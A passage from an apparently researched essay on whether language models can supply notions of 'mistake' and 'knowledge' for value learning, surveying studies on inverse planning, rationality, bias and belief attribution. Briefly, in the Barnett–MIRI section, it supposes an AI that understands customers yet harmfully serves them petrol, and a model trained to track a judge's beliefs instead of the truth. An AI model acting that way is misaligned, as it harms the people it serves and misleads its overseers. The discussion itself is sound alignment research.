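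It's tempting to conclude that text escapes the theorem, since it includes people's own explanations of what they did. But writing is behaviour, just as speech is. Once the policy includes every sentence a person would ever write, the greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for going to the party and another for writing "I regret going to the party". On that reading the person wanted to do both and made no mistake. (This is an inference from the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing before models of this kind existed.)

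What the model adds is a procedure for producing verdicts. Let m(a, s) be the probability it gives that act a in situation s was a mistake. A value learner that relies on m is assuming something like this:

m(a, s) is high when the regret of a in s is positive, and low when the regret is zero

It assumes that ordinary attributions of error are mostly right, which is a normative assumption that didn't come from the text. Someone could take the same model, assume that people are mostly wrong about what counts as a mistake, and replace m with 1 − m throughout. The text is equally consistent with this perverse assumption, so somebody has to choose to trust the attributions.

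Suppose the person who ate a biscuit in the morning and an apple in the evening had told friends that they were trying to eat more fruit. If the model labels the biscuit a lapse but not the apple, only one of the five decompositions, the commonsense pair, fits those labels. The indifferent and greedy pairs fail because they contain no mistakes, and the negated greedy pair fails because it makes everything a mistake.

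The verdicts don't determine how much the person cares. If an apple scores 1 and a biscuit scores b, the regret of eating the biscuit is 1 − b, which is positive for every b below 1. Eating the biscuit was therefore a mistake whether the person slightly prefers apples or loathes biscuits. A system that must weigh breakfast against something else has to ask the model how bad the mistake was, and so relies on a further set of human judgements.

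Years before capable language models existed, *Normative assumptions* described applying machine learning to a large number of human statements about values, along with statements about those statements. This procedure is much like training a language model. Armstrong asked whether we would be comfortable treating the result as the definition of human values. He thought it wouldn't be useless, but that it "probably has some hideous edge case failures".

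He also explained that we can't fix the procedure by adding a database of labelled lies and half-truths, because the labels are also human answers. If one group speaks and another labels, we are using the second group's biases to assess the first group's. He preferred to teach a system to recognize the main human emotions and narratives first, and only then let it interpret what people say. He conceded that this also consists of humans answering questions, but expected it to be more stable than letting a system draw its own categories from everything at once, which is closer to what pretraining does.

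Even so, the theorem leaves the optimistic argument largely intact. The theorem requires an assumption from outside the data, and "people are mostly right about mistakes" is short to state and hard to reject entirely, though the word "mostly" is a weakness.

### Asking the model for labels

The simplest way to use the notion is to describe each act to the model and ask whether it was a mistake. A value learner can then give less weight to the acts that the model labels as mistakes. With two options, one way to do this is to treat a mistaken choice as a coin toss:

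P(a | s, R) = (1 − m) × P(a | s, R, no mistake) + m × ½

Suppose that people choose what they prefer unless they are making a mistake, in which case they choose at random. Without labels, we treat every choice as deliberate, so eating the biscuit proves that the person prefers biscuits. With m = 0.9, meaning a 90% chance that the act was a mistake, the probability of eating the biscuit is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if they prefer biscuits, and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if they prefer apples. The act is then only weak evidence that they prefer biscuits, which is what we want if it was a lapse.

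Whether the biscuit was a mistake depends on what the person wants, which is what the value learner is trying to find out. The model can't label the act without guessing the person's reward function, so the label already assumes much of what the learner is meant to infer. This does no harm when the description includes good evidence, such as the remark about eating more fruit. But when the description contains little evidence, the model can rely only on what people usually want, and it will label the real preferences of someone with unusual tastes as errors. A designer also can't tell from the label alone which guess produced it.

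### Supplying hypotheses and likelihoods

Another approach keeps the guesses explicit by making the language model one part of a Bayesian calculation. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about what a person wants. At each step, the model estimates how likely each available act would be under each hypothesis, given the situation from the person's point of view. After the person acts, the system updates the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule. The model's likelihood estimates serve as P(a | s, R) in Steinhardt and Evans's formula, so the language model replaces the planner that earlier researchers had to write by hand.

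In their first study, a person chooses between Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants in a set of connected rooms. Restaurants are nearly always open, but the person can't tell whether one is open until they can see it. The person passes the open Chinese restaurant, walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns round and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, this makes sense for someone who likes Japanese food best and Chinese second, and who didn't know about the closure when they set out. If it was open, no strong preference explains the walk.

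The system used OpenAI's GPT-4o and weighed 20 hypotheses. It gave "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" a probability of 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. GPT-4o without the Bayesian procedure hardly distinguished between the two situations, giving that hypothesis 1.2% when the restaurant was closed and 1.9% when it was open. Asking it to reason step by step raised the figure for the closed restaurant only to 11.9%. Two other prompting methods wrongly inferred a preference from behaviour, becoming more confident that the person preferred Chinese food because the person ended up eating it.

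The second study used ten walks and seven language models, and compared each system with an ideal observer that the researchers had programmed. With GPT-4o, the full system's probabilities correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.94. The correlation was at least 0.546 for all seven models, while none of the simpler prompting methods produced a significant correlation, whichever model was used. Some smaller models did much better when ordinary code did the final arithmetic. Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgements for this task. They infer that the system matches human intuition because people agreed closely with a similar ideal observer in earlier research.

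They did have human scores for MMToM-QA, a set of questions about what someone searching an apartment is looking for. The last two columns below show results for inverse planning systems. An earlier team built the first system around a smaller model they had trained for the job, and the second is Gelpí and colleagues' system.

| What the person believes or does | Humans | GPT-4 alone | Earlier system | Gelpí and colleagues |
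|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 85.8% | 48.0% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| False belief | 76.7% | 42.7% | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Belief updated during the search | 65.0% | 2.7% | 30.7% | 80.4% |
| Future actions | 68.3% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 64.3% |
| All | 74.0% | 34.0% | 61.7% | 67.5% |

The false-belief row matters most for value learning because it covers people like Williams's drinker. Despite its impressive overall figure, the system barely improved on GPT-4 alone on those questions and scored 30 points below people. The earlier system did much better on them, so inverse planning as such isn't at fault. All of these language models are old by now, and newer ones may need less help. Still, the results show that a model that is good at inferring what people want in general can still do badly when those people are wrong about something.

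The last test was more open-ended. Carol is planning a surprise party for a colleague, Alice, and has seen her choose food four times. On three of those occasions, illness, location or a lack of options kept Alice from eating what she likes. The system assigned a probability of 37.1% to Alice's true tastes, Thai and Indian food. The plain language model assigned them 4.7%, and put 62.2% on her liking plain or comfort food. This is one scenario, and another language model simulated Alice. It also contains no mistakes. Alice chose sensibly given her circumstances, just as the person looking for the Japanese restaurant walked sensibly given what they knew, so these experiments provide a good deal of evidence about how the system handles ignorance and circumstance but very little about how it handles bias.

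A related system leaves less to the language model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a description of a scene and writes a small program that covers the rules of the environment, the person's possible goals and what they can see. Separate software then does the Bayesian inference. On puzzles about food trucks, astronauts and mazes with locked doors, the system's answers correlated with human judgements much better than answers from the same language model prompted directly. When the researchers kept the program but let the language model do the inference, performance dropped significantly.

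Here the designers supplied the notion of a mistake. They required that a person's beliefs be consistent with what the person has seen, and they assumed noisy rationality. This framework can represent ignorance and random slips, but not procrastination. Gelpí and colleagues impose no such rule, so their system could in principle treat procrastination as one more explanation if the language model proposes it. They warn that the model may also propose stereotyped explanations and entrench them.

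Neither team had an independent standard for judging whether people are right. Ying and colleagues say that this kind of social reasoning has no ground truth, so they score the system by its agreement with human raters. Evans and colleagues used the same standard in 2015 and hoped to replace it. With this standard, both the test and the system rely on the assumption that people are mostly right.

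### Using the model as a judge in training

Developers can also use the notion in training by having a language model judge another system's behaviour and turning its judgements into rewards. A judge that rewards a drinks-serving system for satisfying customers could also check whether each customer knew what was in the glass.

Relying on human judges doesn't avoid the notions of mistakes and knowledge. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a person choosing which of two routes an agent should take. The shorter route is better if the agent can manage it, but the person should prefer the longer one if rewarding the shorter would produce an agent that goes astray on the way. One standard method of interpreting such preferences assumes that people judge an act by what an ideal agent could go on to achieve. The paper suggests that they may instead judge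 by what they believe this particular agent can do. If so, a value learner has to account for what the person believed and for the possibility that the belief was false. In principle, a language model could help with this too, by estimating what the person would have preferred had they known how the agent really behaves.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett defended a broad version of this use in 2023. In the discussion that followed, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the plan was to have a future language model judge whether outcomes are good or bad, train a capable agent on those judgments, and assume that someone else has found a way to make the agent adopt the goal it was trained on. Barnett said it basically was, though real engineering would look messier and a better plan might turn up. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction.

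### A function that people can consult

Barnett's case rests on a distinction between a system that understands human values and a function that people can consult about them. A system might understand that the drinker doesn't know about the petrol, yet lie or stay silent when asked. The function returns a verdict whenever someone describes a case. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, came close to being such a function, with judgement approaching that of an average person, and that earlier writers on AI risk had expected this to be hard to build. Applied to "mistake" and "knowledge", his claim is that we can now get a working version of each notion by asking a model, whereas before we would have had to write down a definition.

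He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was studying these risks long before language models existed. They replied that such a function doesn't make a system care about what the function rates as good. Yudkowsky wrote that getting something into a system's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that he had always expected advanced systems to predict human verdicts well. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if anyone could build the machine but don't remove the obstacle to building it. Bensinger doubted that MIRI had ever considered getting a function people could consult an important part of the problem.

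Barnett objected that he had made no claim about caring, and he was right. A definition can be good whether or not a system acts on it. For example, a drinks-serving system that can tell exactly what each customer knows may use this ability to serve petrol to customers who don't know what it is. The system would be terrible, but its notion of knowledge would still be excellent. The MIRI reply therefore doesn't refute the optimistic view of the definitional problem, though it makes that view much less comforting.

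One participant in the discussion observed that as models improve, every concept becomes easier to point to, including the ones we don't want. A model that represents "what the customer knows" will also represent "what a judge would believe the customer knows", and the two agree in nearly every training example. It matters which one training is more likely to instil, and a model's better understanding of people doesn't obviously favour the first.

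Soares made a different objection, which does concern the definition itself. He argued that a model can answer everyday moral questions as well as a person does without picking out concepts that are safe for a powerful system to pursue. When Barnett suggested that ordinary people can pick out such concepts, Soares said that they can't, at least not directly. So the far more capable models released since 2023 don't answer his objection merely by matching human judgement more closely. Barnett considered any standard much higher than human judgement unreasonable. The dispute depends on how hard a system will search for cases where the function is wrong.

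Another critic said that a program can also "consult" human values by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, though nobody thinks this solves much. A defender of Barnett's view replied that the stranger is slow and lacks the context of the decision, whereas a system built on a language model could draw on the model's understanding at every step of its reasoning. This is an advantage for labelling mistakes, because a value learner may have millions of acts to interpret and no person could read them all.

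### If we knew more

Part of the disagreement came from two meanings of "human values". One commenter noted that Barnett and most of his readers meant the values people report when asked, while the MIRI writers meant something closer to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, the wishes we would have if we knew more and thought faster. The commenter said that GPT-4 could supply the first kind, but so could a random person. The second kind would require new ideas and long moral deliberation, which the commenter considered well beyond GPT-4.

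Idealizing values doesn't avoid the definitional problem, because idealized values are defined in terms of mistakes and knowledge. To say what we would want "if we knew more", we need a view of what we don't know, and of what would count as learning it rather than being talked into it. To say what we would want if we thought better, we need a view of which steps in our present thinking are errors. A language model's ordinary notions are good enough for the case of Fred and the two boxes. But someone deciding how to live might revise their views many times, and something has to judge whether each revision corrects a mistake or makes a new one. A model that judged each revision correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get through 50 revisions without an error only about 60% of the time.

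Soares thought it was probably right to specify values indirectly, by pointing a system at whatever people would endorse on reflection, and he didn't consider this especially hard as long as the pointing worked. But he expected this kind of accumulation to turn small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect into large differences in its final recommendations. He would therefore rather point the system at a careful person, or a suitable combination of people, than at a language model's representation of one.

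## Whether models share the human notion of a mistake

The seriousness of Soares's worry depends on how closely a model's representation of people matches real people. Psychologists study how people understand each other with two kinds of test, and both work on language models. In a forward test, the subject reads about someone's situation and predicts what they will choose. In an inverse test, the subject reads about the choice and infers what the person wants. A subject who expects people to make mistakes should predict some bad choices in the forward test and treat each choice as slightly weaker evidence of what the person wants in the inverse test.

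*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) ran both tests on five language models. The best of them did very well on the inverse test and much worse on the forward one. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the scores are out of date. But the mismatch shows that "sharing a human notion" is ambiguous, and better models don't remove that ambiguity.

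### Predicting what people choose

The forward test used an existing collection of human choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. Liu and colleagues asked each model which gamble a person would pick in 9,831 of these problems. Sometimes the model had to answer immediately, and sometimes it could reason step by step first.

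They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with a simple standard of rational choice, which is to take the option with the highest expected value. The expected value is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. An even chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so someone following this rule would choose it over a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices, immediate answer | Same, after reasoning | Correlation with expected value, immediate answer | Same, after reasoning |
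|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.58 | not run | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48, but after reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that they would choose the option with the highest expected value on about 97% of the problems (inferred from the paper's error figure). In effect, it calculated the expected values and predicted that people would choose accordingly.

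The immediate answers were noisier but not much more humanlike. The researchers fitted 18 psychological theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. In the best-fitting theory, the imagined person usually handles probabilities correctly but occasionally ignores them. When the same theory is fitted to real people, they distort probabilities instead.

Some of the gap comes from the set-up. The prompt said that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages an expected-value calculation. This wording can't explain the whole gap, since the prompts for immediate answers also included it and those answers followed expected value much less closely. The answer format also increased the models' error. After reasoning, a model gave a single answer, A or B, which can't match a 60–40 split among people. When the researchers asked GPT-4o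 for percentages instead, its squared error fell from 0.164 to 0.128, but the percentages still correlated more strongly with expected value (0.85) than with people's choices (0.58).

The paper's main text gives GPT-4o's correlation with expected value after reasoning as 0.94, but an appendix gives it as 0.54. The 0.54 is probably a copying error, because the same number appears in the same position in a neighbouring table about people's choices. The higher figure also fits the results when the researchers described the person as a man or a woman in one of three age groups, since every description gave a correlation with expected value between 0.96 and 0.97.

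When GPT-4o was asked to predict a monkey's choices instead of a human's, its predictions were less rational, and they matched actual human choices better than its predictions for humans did (a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55). So the model could predict less rational choices when the prompt called for them, but it didn't do so for people.

Choosing an option with lower expected value isn't always a mistake, since someone who keeps the certain $5 may dislike risk. The forward test measures how well a model predicts people's behavior, and this is only indirect evidence of whether it would identify a mistake.

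### Inferring what people want

For the inverse test, Liu and colleagues adapted a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 of someone else's choices between bags of coloured sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one colour, say black. Someone who takes a single black sweet over a bag of four other colours must like black a lot, whereas taking the only bag on offer reveals nothing. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't rank 47 choices at once, so the researchers had every model compare all 1,081 pairs of choices and built a ranking from the results.

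Psychologists usually model such inferences with a choice rule, which is the formula for noisy rationality with its reliability setting fixed at 1:

P(option) = e^(utility of the option) / sum of e^(utility) over all the options

The utility of a bag is the total utility of the sweets in it. Suppose an ordinary sweet is worth 1, and someone picks one black sweet over two ordinary ones. If black is also worth 1, the probability of that choice is e¹/(e¹ + e²), or about 0.27. If black is worth 2, the options are equally good and the probability is 0.5. The choice is nearly twice as likely from someone who prefers black, so it is fair evidence of that preference.

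A second version of the experiment replaced the sweets with electric shocks, which makes the inference harder. Suppose an ordinary shock is worth −1 and someone can choose one "black" shock or two ordinary ones. They pick the black shock with probability 0.73 if it is as bad as an ordinary one and 0.88 if it is harmless. Because the choice is likely in either case, it is only weak evidence that the black shock is harmless.

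| Correlation between rankings (GPT-4o after reasoning) | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and people | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o and the closest rational model | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| People and the closest rational model | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The rational models here infer preferences from choices by applying Bayes' rule to the choice rule. With sweets, participants' and GPT-4o's rankings both matched these models almost perfectly. With shocks, the rankings from GPT-4o and the other four language models were closer to people's than to any rational model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language models may share some mental shortcuts with people. The language models may also have seen the original experiment in training, but the researchers had reworded the task and shuffled the colours, bags and choices, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-4o matched people much less closely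 when it answered without reasoning first, with correlations of only 0.65 for sweets and 0.51 for shocks.

A correlation of 0.97 is impressive, but no one in the test stories makes a mistake. Each person can see what is in every bag and picks one, so a model can do well just by treating every choice as deliberate, which is reasonable when people are choosing sweets. Participants in Evans and colleagues' donut experiment had better evidence of temptation, because they saw the agent take a detour, and about half of them concluded that the agent didn't prefer the donuts.

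### Which human notion a value learner needs

GPT-4o resembled people interpreting each other's choices more than people making their own. People also treat others as more rational than they are, which makes this result less surprising. Liu and colleagues can't show that the models' predictions of people's choices match the ones people would make, because nobody had asked people to predict choices in these gambles. They do cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than those others were.

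A lottery ticket shows why the difference matters. It costs $2 and offers a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000, so its expected winnings are $1 and a buyer loses $1 on average. Measure utility in dollars, and the choice rule gives

P(buy) = e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^0) ≈ 0.27

One purchase could easily be a random slip, but the probability that ten purchases in ten weeks were all random slips is about two in a million. So we have to change one of our assumptions about the buyer.

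We might infer that they enjoy the draw. If the enjoyment is worth at least $1, buying is at least as good as not buying, and the purchase expresses a preference. Or we might infer that they believe the chance of winning is 3 in 1,000. They would expect to win $3 for their $2, and the purchase is a mistake. The choice rule gives this buyer a 0.73 probability of buying a ticket. It gives the same probability to a buyer who knows the odds and gets $2 worth of enjoyment, so we could not tell the two apart however many purchases we observed. A helpful system should tell the misinformed buyer the odds, but it should probably leave the other one alone.

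Psychologists would add a buyer who knows the odds but still gives the small chance too much weight. Models did poorly on this kind of behaviour in the forward test. Suppose that 30% of people who care only about money would buy the ticket, along with 90% of people who enjoy lotteries, and that the two groups are equally common. A purchase then makes it 75% likely that the buyer enjoys lotteries. If a value learner relies on a model that predicts only 3% of the first group would buy, it will put that probability at 97%, because the model overestimates people's rationality and the learner therefore mistakes some of their errors for preferences.

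Some designers explicitly instruct models to assume that people rarely act against their beliefs. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to infer people's beliefs and goals. Its instructions to the model describe any action inconsistent with a person's beliefs as "very unlikely" unless the person's goal is to hinder someone else, which leaves little room for the model to recognize slips.

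To estimate P(a | s, R), a value learner needs an accurate model of how people really behave, not just of how they interpret each other. But a perfect record of who buys lottery tickets wouldn't show whether buying one is a mistake. The learner also needs the standards people use to judge choices, which do show up in how people interpret each other. Liu and colleagues propose training separate models, one to match human expectations and another to match human behaviour. A value learner would have to combine them, taking its standard for what counts as a mistake from people's judgements and the frequency of mistakes from what people do.

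### Newer models, and models trained on human choices

Later research makes the models look better at predicting error, at least in familiar cases. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) used a chatbot to give 1,648 people classic decision problems. Some problems tested framing, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a distance given in minutes instead of miles. Others tested whether people favored whichever option the chatbot described as the status quo. Before the decision, some participants answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others kept track of several musicians, each described by reference to the one before. The harder conversation strengthened the biases in some of the problems.

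Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked what that person had chosen. Accuracy varied from problem to problem, but overall the predictions reproduced the human biases and the way mental effort strengthened them. This is useful for deciding when a value learner should give someone's choices less weight. It is also quite different from the finding of Liu and colleagues, in which models predicted choices as if people calculated carefully. One likely reason is that psychologists have written about framing and status quo bias for decades, so a model can draw on accounts of those very problems, whereas little has been written about any particular pair among 9,831 gambles.

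The GPT-4 family predicted people better than the newer GPT-5 did, both in individual accuracy and in the pattern of biases, so a more capable model isn't automatically a better guide to human error.

Training on human choices is a more direct remedy. Liu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of gambles, after which it predicted people's choices about as well as programs built for that purpose. Centaur, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B, extends the idea to many kinds of psychology experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes the developers' larger claims for Centaur as a theory of the mind, but accepts that it predicts participants' decisions well. It therefore looks like training on such data can close the gap in the forward test.

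*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Centaur includes no mechanism for how people think, and it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. This objection is about psychology, but it matters more for value learning. Centaur might accurately predict that someone will buy a lottery ticket without indicating whether they value the draw itself or misjudge the odds. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the network that best predicted the agent's behaviour had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

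Experiments with money do have one advantage, because the payoffs are at least a rough guide to what participants want. This brings the data closer to the version of Shah and colleagues' method that learned a planner from tasks with known rewards. It's an open question how well a planner learned from small gambles would apply to decisions about parties and promises.

### Models' own biases

Many more experiments test whether language models make mistakes themselves. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found responses consistent with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. Such results mostly don't show how well models understand human error. A model that anchors on irrelevant numbers may still identify anchoring in someone else, just as a doctor who smokes can still tell you that smoking is bad for you.

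*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' answers with people's on questions about preferences and beliefs. In one version of a preference question, you are given $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, you are given $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are identical, yet most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to preference questions but more rational answers to belief questions, such as judging probabilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Bini and colleagues guess that training on human feedback produces the human-like preferences, while more data and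 computing power produce the accurate beliefs. They tested models from the GPT-4 era, and their explanation is unconfirmed.

Reasoning pushes models' own decisions toward rational choices, as it did their predictions about people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reasoned before answering were consistently more rational than models that didn't.

Even where a model's choices look human, they may come about differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 recent models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when cues suggested a purchase for pleasure, such as a treat, as when they suggested a practical one. People shift the same way, and the theory they tested is that people do so because a treat makes them care less about price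 and more about quality. Only 26% of model-cue combinations showed both changes. Agreement on familiar choices is therefore weak evidence that a model will agree with people on unfamiliar ones.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, come closest to connecting a model's own biases with how it interprets people. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, an open model, that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had exactly equal value, and that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This is no evidence that people like Tenits more, since anyone would rather have 12 than 11. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, as if people had shown a liking for them. A value learner that made the same error would infer preferences from choices that give no evidence of them.

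Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The stronger the loss aversion a paper reported, the more of it the models displayed afterwards, even though the papers described it as a bias. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that labels an error correctly will also avoid it when acting for someone.

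### Asking models to label errors

No published study appears to have run the obvious experiment, which is to describe ordinary choices to a model, ask whether each was a bias, a slip or a preference, and compare its answers with people's. This is surprising, because the optimistic argument depends on models being able to sort choices this way.

The nearest substitute comes from accident investigation, where investigators sort pilots' errors with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It distinguishes errors of skill, errors of judgement and deliberate departures from the rules, which correspond loosely to slips, bad decisions and choices. It also has categories for contributing conditions, such as poor training or bad weather.

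In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a small Llama model to assign these categories to accounts of real general aviation accidents. An accident can belong to several categories, and the model named exactly the right set in 18% of cases, up from 4% before training. The trained model beat GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the main measures, and its score for partly correct answers was 0.88. Part of the training reward depended on how many of the right categories the model named, with no penalty for adding valid categories that didn't apply, which may have encouraged it to name too many. The scores also cover categories for weather and training as well as the pilot's errors, so they don't separately measure how well the model tells a slip from a choice.

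According to iHuman Lab's *Human Factor Analysis of Helicopter Accidents using Large Language Models*, models matched human experts almost perfectly on skill-based errors, scoring near 0.99 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels. They had much more trouble with routine violations, which are habits of breaking the rules. Anyone would call a hand slipping off a lever an error, but a pilot who skips the same check before every flight may be careless, or may have decided that the check isn't worth the time. This is another case of the party problem. An earlier paper, *The process of training ChatGPT using HFACS to analyse aviation accident reports*, also reported difficulty with accidents that depended on what pilots were thinking.

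These models had help that a value learner may not get. Investigators know that the pilot wanted to land safely, and the crash is evidence that something went wrong. They also have a written scheme of definitions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that language models did poorly at the specialized reasoning needed to infer pilots' errors from witnesses' accounts, and designed a prompt that walks the model through the scheme step by step. Nobody has written such a scheme for everyday life, so if models need one there too, the definition problem remains.

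A direct test would take little work. Researchers could write a few hundred short accounts of ordinary choices, some including a remark that suggests regret, such as "I've felt sick about it all week", and ask both people and models whether each choice was a mistake. They would also need to record how often people disagree with each other, since a model can't be expected to match human judgment on cases where people don't agree.

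## Whether models can tell what a person knows from what is true

A value learner needs notions of both mistakes and knowledge, and researchers have tested the notion of knowledge much more directly. A learner that can't distinguish what a person believes from what is true will misinterpret even simple acts, and more evidence will make its misinterpretation worse.

The man with the petrol shows how quickly this happens. Suppose one person in a thousand wants to drink petrol, and people raise a glass 95% of the time when they believe it holds what they want and 1% of the time when they believe it holds something else. If a value learner recognizes that the man believes he has gin, it will put the chance that he wants petrol at about one in 100,000. If it assumes he knows what is in the glass, it will put the chance at 9%. That figure rises to 90% if he makes the same mistake with another bottle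 the next day.

To avoid this, the learner has to work out what is in the glass, what the man believes is in it, and what someone with that belief would do. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others "theory of mind". *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) says that it is contested whether language models have this ability, and that nearly all the research looks only at behaviour. A value learner doesn't need to settle that dispute if it gets the right answers, including in unfamiliar cases.

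### When people say what they believe

The easiest case is when the person states the belief. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford built KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, which they released as a preprint in October 2024 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" for 500 true statements and 500 false ones. The right answer is always yes, because the question is about the user's belief, not whether X is true.

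The published version covers 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek models. The publisher's summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025), gives separate averages for models from before and after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

| Average result | Models before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
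| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when "I believe" a false statement instead of a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when "Mary believes" a false statement instead of a true one | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The last row suggests that the newer models had little trouble with false beliefs in general, since they could report Mary's false beliefs almost as reliably as her true ones. But when the believer was the user, they tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. This may be because developers train chat assistants to correct users, though that is a guess. A value learner that observes people from outside is closer to the Mary case, and one that interviews them is closer to the user case.

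In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou describes a user who tells ChatGPT that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes we use. The model explains that the idea is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to. He was surprised to find the problem even in models built for reasoning.

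### Answering a different question

Nguyen and Salim (August 2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*. They report giving the "Do I believe that X?" task to ten open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 18 expressions in place of "believe", ranging from "suppose" and "was told" to "seriously doubt".

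The wording made a large difference. Nguyen and Salim measured the gap between a model's accuracy when X was true and its accuracy when X was false. Averaged over the ten models, the gap was 28 points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models acknowledged doubts about false claims more often than doubts about true ones. We would expect that reversal if the models were assessing whether the doubt is justified.

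When users said they were 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models were at least 73% accurate on both true and false claims. When users said they were 100% confident, the models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points. Both certainty and a vague memory seem to prompt models to correct the user, so no simple rule about confidence explains the pattern.

Nguyen and Salim then looked at the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They had another language model classify 9,000 of these passages, and checked its judgement against their own on 200 more. In 42.9% of the passages, the main step was to check whether X was true. When X was false, that kind of reasoning led to the right answer only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for all other reasoning. For example, one user said they supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist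 rule, and asked whether they supposed this. A Gemma model correctly pointed out that the rulers were Muslim and the pope was Urban II, but wrongly concluded that the answer was no.

This pattern alone doesn't show that checking facts causes the errors, because some prompts might make both more likely. The researchers therefore added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

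| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

All three instructions also reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief. That reminder can't explain the differences in their effects, so those must come mostly from the wording about fact-checking. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can report the belief but mistake the task, answering whether X is true when the question is about what the user believes.

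Individual models varied widely around these averages. With "believe" and no instruction, Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from a newer family, acknowledged 33%. When the researchers forbade fact-checking, Gemma acknowledged 100% and Qwen 96%. Qwen's increase would be hard to explain if the model had no usable notion of what a user believes.

They also tried changing the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. Nine of the ten models put more attention on the claim when they answered wrongly. Reducing that attention in Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in recognizing the same kind of claim as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The change had little or no effect in the other nine models, and one of them got worse.

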